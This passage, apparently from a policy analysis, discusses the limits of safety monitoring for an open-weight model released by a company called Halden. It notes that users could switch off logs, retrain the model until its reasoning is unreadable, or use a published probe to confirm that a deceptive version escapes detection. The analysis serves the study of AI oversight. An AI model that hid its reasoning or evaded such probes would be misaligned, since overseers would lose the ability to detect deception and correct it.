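However, Halden could not withdraw copies of the model after release or make users run a monitor. The log that its safety reviewers found reassuring would protect only users who kept it switched on. The week before release would be Halden's last chance to act on the alarm, so the case for delaying by default is stronger than for a model it runs on its own servers. Users could also retrain the model until its reasoning became unreadable, and no duty on Halden could prevent that. Publishing the probe with the weights would help honest users monitor their copies, but it would also let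 anyone who wanted a deceptive version easily check that the probe did not flag it.
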